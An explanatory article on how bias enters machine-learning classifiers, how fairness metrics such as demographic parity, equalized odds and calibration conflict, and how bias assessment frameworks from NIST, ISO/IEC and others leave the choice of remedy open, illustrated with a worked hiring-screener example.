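# Matching Remedies to Types of Bias in AI Systems

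## How bias enters an AI system and how it is measured

Bias in an AI system is an unjustified or harmful systematic difference in how the system treats groups of people. The problem predates modern machine learning. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the UK's Commission for Racial Equality found a medical school guilty of discrimination in 1988 because the algorithm that shortlisted its interview candidates was biased against women and applicants with non-European names. Computer systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, and newer ones write text and produce images. The harm can be allocative, when a system withholds something of value from a group, or representational, when it stigmatises or stereotypes a group.

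The right remedy for bias depends on its source. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates this with two imagined colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. A co-worker who is hiring lab technicians builds a model to predict which applicants are suitable and notices that it favours men. He also collects more data on women, but the model still favours men. The heart-attack model had been trained on too few women, so more data helped. The hiring model had been trained on suitability ratings assigned by people, and those ratings were biased, so more ratings from the same source could not help.

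### How a model is built

Both models are classifiers, which sort people into categories such as "suitable" and "unsuitable". Developers collect past cases and run a training procedure that finds a sorting rule to fit them, rather than writing the rule by hand. Suresh and Guttag illustrate these steps with a loan-approval system.

The team first chooses a population (everyone in the state, say, or everyone who has applied for a loan before) and takes a sample from it. For each person in the sample, the team records features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label, which is the outcome the model should predict. In this example, the label is whether the person paid back a loan. The team then fills in missing values, merges occupations into broader categories and splits the data. Of 1,000 people, 600 might go into a training set, 100 into a validation set for comparing versions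 of the model, and 300 into a test set that the team doesn't use until the end.

Training adjusts the model to meet an objective, usually by shrinking a number that gets smaller as the model's predictions get closer to the labels. The trained model typically gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the team must choose the threshold above which the system recommends approval. Once the system is in use, a loan officer sees the recommendation and makes a decision, perhaps about applicants quite unlike the people in the original sample.

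Bias can enter at any of these points. A lender observes repayment only among people to whom it lent, so its past refusals affect who appears in the data. Income may be a poor measure of the financial resources of people who are paid irregularly. An objective that counts only total errors gives little weight to errors on a small group. A threshold that suits the lender's costs may turn away many reliable borrowers in one group and few in another. The loan officer may also overrule the system for some applicants but not others.

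### Data, algorithmic and deployment bias

Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of bias, classified by the stage of a system's life at which each arises: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias. Many other schemes exist. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) compares the terms in nine papers and finds broad agreement on three stages where bias originates (data, model development and implementation), but much less on the names and boundaries of the finer types. The three stages correspond to three families: data bias, algorithmic bias and deployment bias.

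Data bias is bias that a model would learn even if it fitted its training data perfectly. One type is historical bias, which arises when the data accurately reflect an unequal world. Suresh and Guttag give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Embeddings learned from news and web pages associate "nurse" with words for women and "engineer" with words for men.

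Representation bias is also a matter of data, and it comes in two forms that need separate names. Underrepresentation means that a group's share of the data is smaller than its share of the population the system serves. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, against 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier that learned from them did significantly worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in a picture from Pakistan or India. Selection bias is more specific: whether a person enters the data depends on both group and outcome. Medical records of an infection may cover only patients whom doctors thought ill enough to test. If doctors test one group more readily than another, the records will misstate how the illness differs between the groups. (A group can also be too small for a model to learn well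 without any sampling fault. Suresh and Guttag mention pregnant people, who might make up 5% of a perfectly drawn sample of adults aged 18 to 40.)

Suresh and Guttag use "measurement bias" for errors in both features and labels, but it helps to separate the two because their remedies differ. Label bias means that the recorded outcome is wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. Measurement bias, in the narrower sense, means that an input feature records the same underlying fact differently for different groups. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, is susceptible to both. Its developers had data on arrests, not on crimes, and police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. Using past arrests as an input therefore introduces measurement bias, and using a later arrest as the outcome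 introduces label bias.

The related word *proxy* has two common meanings in this literature. Suresh and Guttag use it for any measurable stand-in for something unmeasurable, as a credit score stands in for creditworthiness. Here it means a feature, or a combination of features, that can predict a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that defines the groups being compared. A zip code can be a proxy for race. Deleting the protected attribute from the data often achieves little because proxies for it remain. The chapter *Classification* in the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) gives the example of browsing history. A visit to a single website is only weakly correlated with being female, but many such signals together allow a fairly accurate guess.

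Algorithmic bias is bias that the choice of model, objective or training procedure adds or amplifies. Aggregation bias arises when developers fit one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. For example, HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, relates differently to diabetes complications across ancestries, so a single rule will misjudge some patients, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Scholars classify aggregation bias differently. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that Suresh and Guttag place it in model building, as a limitation of the model, whereas another well-known scheme counts it among the problems that pass from the data to the algorithm.

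Learning bias is the clearest case of algorithmic bias. Pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it smaller, can widen the gap in performance between common and rare kinds of examples, because a model with limited capacity keeps what it learned about the most frequent features. Training methods that protect the privacy of individual records have a similar effect, since they reduce the influence of unusual data. Evaluation bias is a less clear case, because an unrepresentative benchmark affects which models developers choose but does not alter the models themselves. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so a facial analysis product could fail badly on dark-skinned women and still score well.

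Deployment bias arises from where and how people use a finished system, and from who those people are. For example, courts have used tools designed to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences, which the tools were not built to do. The bias often arises because developers test a system as if it would decide alone, when in practice a person reads the output and decides. That person may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when one should question it. Use can also create a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data that developers later use to train or evaluate it. If a factory watches one site more closely than the others, it will find more mistakes there, and the higher count will seem to justify watching that site even more closely.

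*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* keeps the seven sources of bias and adds two for systems that generate text or act on a user's behalf. Retrieval bias applies to systems that look up material, and memory bias applies to systems that store it between tasks.

One system can have several of these sources of bias at once, so a developer who finds one can't assume it is the only one. COMPAS combines bias in its arrest data with bias from its use in sentencing. Arias-Duart and colleagues found a similar mixture in a single Spanish study of hearing loss. Most participants had cochlear implants from the same manufacturer, the control group tended to be better educated than the others, and the list of occupations at first omitted homemakers, who turned out to be 35% of the women and none of the men. One source can also make another worse. For example, pruning can do the most damage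 to a group that was already scarce in the data.

### Measuring the difference between groups

Fairness measures compare a system's decisions across groups. Write $Y=1$ for a person who is truly qualified, $\hat{Y}=1$ for a person the system accepts, and $A$ for the person's group, which is either $a$ or $b$. The simplest measure is the demographic parity difference, the gap between groups in the rate of favourable decisions:

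$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=b)\right|$$

Demographic parity requires a system to accept the same percentage of each group, regardless of who is qualified. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to it. A company could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. It also rules out a perfect predictor when the groups differ in their rate of qualification.

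Their alternatives look at errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people whom the system accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates:

$$\left|\mathrm{TPR}_a-\mathrm{TPR}_b\right|$$

The equalized odds difference takes in both kinds of error and reports the larger gap:

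$$\max\left(\left|\mathrm{TPR}_a-\mathrm{TPR}_b\right|,\ \left|\mathrm{FPR}_a-\mathrm{FPR}_b\right|\right)$$

A perfect predictor scores zero on both measures. Their weak point is $Y$, because in practice a developer has recorded labels rather than the truth. According to the textbook chapter, equal error rates do not help when the labels reflect existing injustice.

Calibration concerns the score, $R$, and not the decision. A score is calibrated by group if

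$$P(Y=1\mid R=r,\ A=a)=r$$

for every score $r$ and every group $a$. Of the people who score 0.7, in other words, 70% should turn out to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. Ordinary training often gets close to this without any special effort. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan fitted a standard model to US census data on income and found it nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Calibration is worth having, but a developer who reports it has not necessarily done anything about bias.

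These conditions cannot all hold when the groups' true rates of qualification differ. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its true rate, so the groups' average scores differ, which violates demographic parity. If qualified people also had the same average score in both groups, and so did unqualified people, the group averages could match the true rates only if every qualified person scored 1 and every unqualified person scored 0.

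For example, a system that accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in each of two groups has an equalized odds difference of zero. If each group has 100 people, with 50 qualified in the first and 25 in the second, the system accepts 50 people in the first group (40 qualified and 10 unqualified) and 35 in the second (20 qualified and 15 unqualified). The demographic parity difference is therefore 15 percentage points. Accepted people are also less likely to be qualified in the second group, at 57% compared with 80% in the first.

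Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration and balanced average scores can coexist only if prediction is perfect or the groups' true rates are equal. Even satisfying all the conditions approximately requires data close to one of those two cases.

The conflict surfaced in public over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using an identity that links the false positive rate to a group's rate of reoffending $p$ and to the precision (PPV), the share of high-risk labels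 that prove correct:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}$$

In the Florida data, $p$ was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose, for illustration, that in both groups precision is 60% and the tool flags 65% of those who reoffend. The false positive rate must then be about 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. (A "positive" here is the unfavourable outcome, unlike in hiring.) The identity does not settle whether COMPAS is fair. It uses the recorded rates, so if uneven policing inflates one of them, the false positive rate calculated from it will also be wrong.

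Sampling noise also affects measurements of bias, because auditors often compare small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) found that standard measures frequently flag gaps in such groups that are essentially due to chance, while rigid cut-offs miss real gaps in larger groups.

### Where a remedy can act

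Researchers usually classify technical remedies by where they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing changes the trained model's outputs. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications, of which 123 used pre-processing, 212 used in-processing, 56 used post-processing, and 70 used more than one. These counts show where researchers have worked, which is not necessarily where bias most often arises.

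Practical constraints influence whether developers use pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing. A team can pre-process data without knowing which model will later use them. In-processing can preserve the most accuracy because training optimizes for fairness and accuracy together, but it requires access to the raw data and the training code. Post-processing works on a model built by someone else, without access to its internals, but a common version sets different thresholds for different groups, which many people find objectionable. These constraints have little to do with the source of the bias. Post-processing may well close the measured gap even when the problem began in the data. The three categories also exclude some remedies, such as changing how a loan officer uses a score, which does not alter the data, training or outputs.

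### One gap, two records

In a constructed example, a company wants a hiring screener that learns from its past records. Groups A and B each had 600 applicants, of whom 300 were qualified, so the true qualification rates are equal. But the company's records are faulty, and the example has two versions that differ in what went wrong.

Record 1 has label bias because managers marked 150 of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. Record 2 has selection bias because 200 of B's qualified applicants never entered the data, though its labels are correct.

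| | Applicants on record | Recorded as qualified | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both records | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Group B, Record 1 | 600 | 150 | 25% |
| Group B, Record 2 | 400 | 100 | 25% |

Suppose the screener learns to reproduce its record exactly, and the developer tests it on that same record. Every measure is then the same for both records. The screener accepts 50% of A and 25% of B, a demographic parity difference of 25 percentage points. It accepts everyone marked as qualified and nobody else, so the equal opportunity and equalized odds differences are zero and the scores are perfectly calibrated.

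Hardt and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. They described two lenders. The first uses a score based partly on a trait such as the languages an applicant speaks at home, which helps predict repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. The second uses a score based on wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups. They chose the numbers so that groups, scores and outcomes had exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test based on these three could tell the lenders apart.

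The developer of the hiring screener is in the same position. They could respond to a 25-point gap by correcting labels, searching for missing applicants, changing the training or moving the threshold, but they need a way to find out which one to choose.

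## What assessment frameworks say about sources and remedies

The developer of the hiring screener might consult an assessment framework, a published guide to finding and responding to bias. Standards bodies, government agencies and research institutes have written many such frameworks, and most are voluntary. A common complaint is that they describe the sources of bias at length but leave readers to work out the remedies.

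Whether the complaint is fair depends on how specific an instruction has to be. A framework can name a source of bias, such as prejudice in managers' ratings. It can require a team to mitigate the bias without saying how. It can list available techniques, such as correcting labels, collecting more data or moving a threshold. It can also give a rule for choosing among them, such as correcting wrong labels before changing the model. Nearly all frameworks name sources and several list techniques, but few give rules for choosing, and those rules are incomplete.

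### Identifying sources and planning mitigation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one of the broadest accounts of bias in AI, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022; Special Publication 1270). It divides bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose ordinary rules favour some groups, even when nobody is prejudiced. Statistical bias comes from unrepresentative samples, wrong data or a model that fits the data badly. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who build and use a system.

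A diagram splits these into about 50 types, and they cut across the division into data, algorithmic and deployment bias. Human bias, for example, includes both errors by the people who label data and the complacency of people who rely on a finished system. Labelling errors need to be remedied in the data and complacency in the workplace.

The assessment follows a system through pre-design, design and development, testing, and deployment. Early in development, the team should check its requirements against the available data, identify potential sources of bias and plan how to mitigate them. It should then test whether the mitigation works and confirm before deployment that the system stays within limits set in advance. The finished model's specification must record both the sources the team identified and the techniques it used, but NIST gives no rule that connects the two.

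Schwartz and colleagues warn that organisations often default to overly technical solutions, which cannot account for a system's effects on society. They also warn against relying on awareness to control human biases, because these are mostly unconscious.

Their example of software that identifies gender from faces shows why a further rule would help. Such software often misclassifies boys as female and older women as male. Its accuracy is lower for some groups both because the training data are unrepresentative and because male and female faces differ less in some groups. More data would address only the lack of representation.

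NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers all risks from AI, including bias. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation maps the context in which a system will operate, measures the risks, and decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the most important ones. The framework divides bias into three categories (systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive) but doesn't assign a remedy to any of them.

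IEEE 7003-2024, an algorithmic bias standard from the engineers' association IEEE, also focuses on process. Its main output is a "bias profile", which a team maintains throughout a system's life to record who is affected, how the data represent them, the risks and the evaluation results. The profile makes the team's decisions traceable but doesn't determine what they should be.

STANDING Together, an international project on health data, published 29 consensus recommendations in 2024. The project asks people who compile a dataset to document whom it includes, whom it leaves out and how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity. People who use the data should check how well a system performs for the groups at risk. These steps help most with underrepresentation, which good documentation can reveal directly. Documentation doesn't reveal that a diagnosis is wrong unless someone has checked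 it.

### Techniques arranged by stage

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) go further in two joint documents. The first, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021), is a technical report that sets no requirements. It traces unwanted bias to human thinking, data and engineering decisions. Human sources include automation bias and confirmation bias. Data sources include the labelling process, unrepresentative sampling and missing features. Engineering sources include the choice of features, algorithm and training settings.

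The report then covers how to treat bias from a system's inception to its deployment. A summary in the catalogue of the AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative, gives examples of the report's advice. Businesses can look for more representative data when studying their data, and use more inclusive labels when preparing it. During modelling, they can experiment with causal and adversarial methods (adversarial training penalises a model when a second model can predict people's groups from the first model's outputs). During evaluation, they can examine combinations of attributes, such as sex and ethnicity together.

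This advice covers remedies as well as sources, pairing unrepresentative data with better sampling and poor labels with better labelling. But it is organised by stage of work, which is only a rough guide to the source of bias, because a team preparing data may face label bias, selection bias and measurement bias at once.

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), the Alan Turing Institute's fairness workbook, has a similar structure and is written mainly for British civil servants. It covers fairness in the data, the purpose of an application, model design, the choice of metrics, how people use the system and the wider social setting. Teams carry out a bias self-assessment, plan how to manage the risks and write a position statement on fairness. Group exercises give them practice in choosing a definition of fairness for a particular case and in correcting bias that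 arises when staff use a system.

At least one framework, the workbook, offers remedies. One appendix sets out technical remedies by project stage in 4 pages, and another maps biases across the same life cycle in 27. A reader can compare the two to find techniques available at the stage where a bias arose. This narrows the choice, although the best place to act is sometimes a different stage. For example, a team using a model built by another company may have to adjust the model's outputs even when the bias came from the training data.

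*Confronting Bias* (2021), from the software industry association BSA, matches remedies to sources of bias more directly. Its list of practices for each phase includes adding real or synthetic records to rebalance unrepresentative data, and giving labellers clear, repeatable guidelines to prevent labelling bias. However, guidelines for future labelling do not repair old labels, and the list does not cover what a company should do when it finds both problems and can afford to fix only one.

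Some frameworks focus on measurement instead. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes a standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre that rates the fairness of AI systems in three steps, ending with bias tests. The standard currently covers only tabular data and supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A rating can show that the hiring screener treats groups A and B differently, but not which remedy the screener needs.

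### What ISO/IEC requires in treating bias

The second ISO/IEC document, technical specification TS 12791, deals specifically with treating unwanted bias. AI Standards Hub's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) records that no international standard defined the steps for doing this when work on the specification began. ISO published the specification in October 2024. The details below come from the final draft, which ISO members voted on between June and September 2024.

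In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) requires much more for finding and documenting bias than for choosing a remedy.

An organisation must identify the people a system could affect and document where its data came from, how it selected them and how people labelled them. It must set its error tolerances before evaluating the system, and justify them. It must measure the quality of the data for each group at risk, including any imbalance in the labels. If the data don't record group membership but the organisation can identify it from them, it must add this information for testing. A credit-scoring company, for example, can leave gender out of the model but keep it in a separate field to check the results.

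The specification also requires tests of the whole system, because people can introduce bias in how they read and use its output. These tests must involve users where appropriate. After launch, the organisation must keep checking that its treatments work. The draft warns that mitigation can fail or make the bias worse.

The central requirement on remedies is that an organisation "shall assess and treat" the risks of bias it has identified. Some response is therefore compulsory, but the clauses on how to respond are looser. An organisation that finds bias in its training data "shall consider" adjusting them, for example by distributing examples more evenly across categories. It "should consider" further methods based on data, on the model, or on changes made after training, which correspond roughly to pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. The clauses give no guidance on when to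 prefer one of these methods.

A later clause lists 26 techniques, or groups of techniques, and some entries do mention the problem they address:

- Regularization, an extra term in the training objective, can give more weight to what the model learns from under-sampled data.
- Constraints on the model can stop it from learning proxies for demographic groups.
- Additional data sources can make a dataset more representative of the population a system serves.
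- Changes to data collection can avoid or reduce feedback loops.

ISO/IEC covers remedies as well as sources of bias, but these entries are only partial rules because they describe what a technique can do, not when to choose it. For example, regularization and additional data both address underrepresentation, but the entries don't include guidance on which to try first.

There is also a gap for label bias, as none of the 26 entries covers correcting existing labels that are wrong more often for one group. The closest entries are filtering out low-quality samples and retraining an existing model on accurate data. The specification does recommend good ways to prevent and detect label bias, such as checking samples, including test cases with known answers and comparing the labels that several people give to the same record. It also warns against assuming that manual labels are of high quality.

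Listing a technique without saying when it works can mislead readers. According to one entry, for example, raising a decision threshold tends to give more people a positive outcome. That is true if a low score is favourable, as when a lender rejects applicants whose predicted risk of default exceeds the threshold. But if a hiring screener accepts applicants with high scores, raising the threshold means it accepts fewer people.

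The draft recommends selecting techniques at the inception stage, before a team has tested its data. The team can make provisional plans then, but it may not yet know whether its problem lies in the sample, the labels or the features.

### The draft European standard

European standards bodies are writing a more demanding document, prEN 18283, to support the EU AI Act. According to *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the project's entry at DIN, the German standards institute, work began in November 2024 and an English draft is listed for November 2026. The standard's scope includes assessing and treating bias from data and from other factors, such as algorithm design. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that a companion standard on datasets refers to prEN 18283 normatively, so a company following the dataset standard will also need to follow the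 parts it cites.

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the draft that opened for public comment in October. The draft requires a system's provider to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set its error tolerances before testing. The results go into a bias profile in the system's technical documentation. The provider bears the burden of showing that the system is acceptable.

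These rules would make it harder to choose a favorable metric after seeing the results. But they only govern how a provider judges a system, so a provider could meet the same tolerance by correcting labels or by moving a threshold. The draft is also weaker on deployment bias, because it requires testing of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes.

The draft could still change. For now, NIST's special publication, the Turing workbook and the two ISO/IEC documents compare as follows.

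| Framework | Sources of bias | Mitigation | Techniques | Rule for choosing by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 1270 | Systemic, statistical, human | Recommended | General guidance | None, but warns against some poor matches |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Human, data, engineering | Suggested | Advice for each stage | Rough match by stage |
| Turing workbook | Mapped across the project | Part of risk management | Appendix arranged by stage | Rough match by stage |
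| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Based on TR 24027 | Required | 26 entries | Partial, and none for correcting labels |

### Why frameworks leave the choice open

One reason is that these documents cover many kinds of system. ISO/IEC calls its treatment techniques "agnostic of context", and NIST wants methods that work across industries. A rule suited to loan applications might do harm in medicine, where groups can differ in their true rates of disease. Specialists can add some of the missing detail. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions researchers who supplemented NIST's guidance with a list of biases specific to medicine.

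Techniques also change faster than standards. TS 12791 took more than two and a half years to get from its first recorded stage to publication. Its scope is limited to classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers), yet by 2024 it also included advice on instructions and randomness settings for systems that generate text. A detailed rule written in 2022 might have left out systems that many readers were using by the time the rule was published.

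The most serious reason is that choosing a remedy can involve choosing between values. Napolitano points out that the fairness measures conflict when groups differ in their rates of qualification, so someone has to decide which measure matters most. A technical committee has no special authority to make that decision. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, discusses both legitimacy and feasibility as limits on what standards can settle. Leslie and colleagues also start from the fact that people disagree about what fairness means.

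Assessment frameworks have a good reason to leave the choice of metric open, but a weaker one for saying so little about sources of bias. Collecting more ratings from prejudiced managers will not correct the existing ratings. That is a factual matter, so a framework could say it without taking a side on demographic parity. It could also tell teams to check the labels before they rebalance the data, and still allow exceptions.

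Without such rules, practitioners have to diagnose the bias and choose the remedy themselves. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that it remains unclear to a company trying to comply with policy which biases in data lead to discriminatory models, and what evidence would show that it had done enough to correct them. The paper proposes "Data Bias Profiles" to help with the diagnosis. Large companies can hire specialists to answer these questions, but a small one may choose whichever technique its software already offers, and its paperwork could look as complete as a large company's.

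### Applying the specification to the hiring screener

In Record 1, managers marked 150 of B's 300 qualified applicants as unqualified. This example shows where the instructions in TS 12791 stop. The company first documents that its labels are managers' judgments, then sets its tolerances. Suppose it allows true and false positive rates to differ between groups by at most five percentage points.

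Next it tests the data by comparing positive and negative examples within each group, as the specification suggests. The ratio is 1 to 1 for A and 1 to 3 for B. This shows an imbalance but not its cause, since Record 2, which is missing applicants, has the same ratios. Comparing each record with the full list of applicants would expose the problem in Record 2, but Record 1 would pass because nobody is missing from it.

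The recommended checks on labels are more useful here. If accurate reviewers re-examined a random sample of 60 of the 450 B applicants marked as unqualified, they would expect to find about 20 who were qualified. A similar sample of A applicants marked as unqualified would contain no qualified people. Asking a second manager to label the same applicants might not reveal the bias, because two managers with the same prejudice would agree.

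Suppose the company does find the errors. It must now treat the risk, and the specification leaves at least three responses open.

It could rebalance the data by adding two copies of each of B's 150 applicants recorded as qualified, so that B has 450 positive and 450 negative examples. The wrong labels remain, so a screener that reproduces the recorded labels exactly still accepts only 150 of B's 600 real applicants.

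The company could instead adjust the decisions after training and accept 150 more people from B. The screener gives all 450 rejected applicants the same score, so the company would have to pick at random. On average, it would choose 50 qualified and 100 unqualified people. B's acceptance rate would then match A's, but a third of B's qualified applicants would still be rejected.

Finally, it could correct the labels and retrain. The screener would then accept all 300 of B's qualified applicants and nobody else.

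| Response | B applicants accepted | Truly qualified among them | True positive rate, correct labels | True positive rate, old labels | False positive rate, old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalance the data | 150 | 150 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Accept 150 more at random | 300 | 200 | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| Correct the labels | 300 | 300 | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Group A's true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% throughout. If the company corrects its training data but still tests against the old labels, rebalancing meets its five-point tolerance even though it changes nothing for B's applicants. Correcting the training labels fails the test, with the same score as accepting people at random. The company can recognise the right remedy only if it also corrects the labels in its test data.

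## Telling one source of bias from another

The hiring company's two records give identical results on every fairness measure, but an ideal screener, which accepts every truly qualified applicant and nobody else, would accept group B at a different rate on each record. On Record 1, where managers mislabelled half of B's qualified applicants, it accepts 300 of the 600 people in each group (50%). On Record 2, where 200 of B's qualified applicants are missing, it accepts 300 of A's 600 people (50%) and 100 of B's 400 (25%).

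Equal acceptance rates are therefore a sensible target for Record 1 but a harmful one for Record 2. On Record 2, the company would have to accept 100 unqualified people to bring B up to 50%, or reject 150 qualified people to bring A down to 25%. The developer needs to know which record they have before trying to close the gap.

### Bias as a distortion of a fair world

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) treats recorded data as a distorted version of a hypothetical "fair world" that nobody can observe. On this account, a model is fair if it would be accurate in the fair world, regardless of its accuracy on the recorded data.

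Take all the people in one group who share the same features. Let $p$ be the share of them who are truly qualified and $p_D$ the share whom the data show as qualified. Under label bias, everyone appears in the data but some labels flip, with a probability that depends only on a person's group and true label. If $m$ is the chance that a qualified person is marked unqualified, and $n$ is the chance of the opposite error, then

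$$p_D=(1-m)\,p+n\,(1-p)$$

This is a straight-line relation between the true and recorded rates. Under selection bias, the labels are correct but some people are missing, again with a probability that depends only on group and label. If the data include a qualified person with probability $k_1$ and an unqualified one with probability $k_0$, the odds change by a constant factor:

$$\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}=\frac{k_1}{k_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

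For group B, Record 1 has $m=1/2$ and $n=0$, while Record 2 has $k_1=1/3$ and $k_0=1$. The difference shows once the data include a useful feature. Suppose that each group has 150 applicants with strong CVs, 300 with average ones and 150 with weak ones, and that a CV of a given strength means the same in both groups.

| CV | Truly qualified, both groups | B's recorded rate, Record 1 | B's recorded rate, Record 2 |
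|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 40% | 57% |
| Average | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| All applicants | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In Record 1, each of B's rates is half the true rate. In Record 2, the odds are a third of the true odds, so strong candidates have higher rates than in Record 1 and weak ones have lower rates. Because A's labels are correct, the developer could compare B's rates with A's to see which pattern fits.

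The example also shows why a correct model can fail a fairness test. A realistic screener has access to CVs but not to who is actually qualified, so its best possible scores for strong, average and weak candidates are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. On Record 1, the average score is 0.5 in both groups. On Record 2, group B has only 70 strong candidates left, with 200 average and 130 weak ones. Its average score falls to 0.455 because the qualified people missing from the record had better CVs, on average, than the people who remain.

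Favier and colleagues proved that this happens whenever selection works against only one group, unless the features carry no information about the label. The correct model then still has a demographic parity gap on the selected data, even if the groups are equally qualified in the fair world. A developer who trains the model until the gap disappears will give B's applicants scores that are too high. Some remedies that act on the data before training, such as reweighting, can avoid this error.

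### Many explanations for the same data

Comparing CVs worked because the example assumed that the managers' errors did not depend on the CV. Suppose instead that they wrongly rejected 29% of B's qualified applicants with strong CVs, 50% of those with average CVs and 62% of those with weak ones. The recorded rates would be 57%, 25% and 8%, the same as in Record 2, even though nobody would be missing.

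Data can still rule out some explanations. In one of Favier and colleagues' toy datasets, the favourable outcome goes to none of the men with a bachelor's degree, 75% of those with a master's and all of those with a doctorate. The figures for women are 0%, 50% and 67%, which is two-thirds of the men's rate at every level. Label bias could explain this pattern if men and women with the same degree deserve the outcome equally often, but not if men and women deserve it equally often overall, because the men's figures would require an overall rate of 71% and the women's a rate between 27% and 41%.

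But ruling out one explanation usually leaves many others. A second toy dataset is compatible with any true rate from one-third to two-thirds, and each rate implies a different amount of mislabelling. Selection bias is even harder to exclude, because if a developer assumes two groups are equally qualified overall, some pattern of missing people can always account for the gap. Favier and colleagues conclude that the data alone cannot determine which decision thresholds would be fair. Even their tests for ruling out explanations require exact recorded rates for every kind of person, which real datasets rarely provide.

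Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, showed that many fairness methods also rely on an often unstated assumption that bias preserves the ranking of people within each group. Setting a different threshold for each group makes sense only if that is true. They give the example of a screener that favours men and recognises them partly by pronouns. A man who writes his CV in the third person, with many uses of "he", may outrank an equally good man who writes "I", and no group threshold can correct that ranking.

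*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) sets out stronger assumptions under which a researcher can recover the decisions people deserved from the unfair ones they received. Unfairness must run in one direction, so that nobody in the disadvantaged group gets an undeserved acceptance and nobody in the advantaged group gets an undeserved rejection. The data must also contain a feature that helps predict the deserved decision but has no separate effect on the actual decision. CV strength would qualify in Record 1 if the managers' errors were unrelated to it, but nothing in the record can confirm that.

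Another approach compares data from several places or periods. If a hidden selection rule differs between hospitals, the observed patterns shift in all the variables that influence selection. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) uses these shifts to distinguish selection bias from confounding, in which an unmeasured factor affects several variables. A company with a single set of hiring records can't use this approach because it has no such shifts to compare.

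### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

In *No Fair Lunch*, a paper on medical imaging, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) give a clear account of how causes of bias that look alike call for different remedies. They trace the path from a patient's disease to the image and then to the label. A patient's group can affect how common the disease is (prevalence), how it looks in the image (presentation) or how people label it (annotation). Each of these disparities can be fair or unfair, and a model should learn only the fair ones.

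An unfair prevalence disparity can arise when a model learns to predict biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. If some racial groups have less access to dermatology clinics, the data will misrepresent how common the disease is in those groups. Jones and colleagues consider several remedies valid here, including collecting more data, resampling the data to correct the imbalance, and training the model to ignore information about race. The difference in Alzheimer's disease prevalence between age groups, by contrast, is fair. Older people really are at greater risk, so a model that reads brain scans should use signs of age, and forcing it to ignore them would make its predictions worse.

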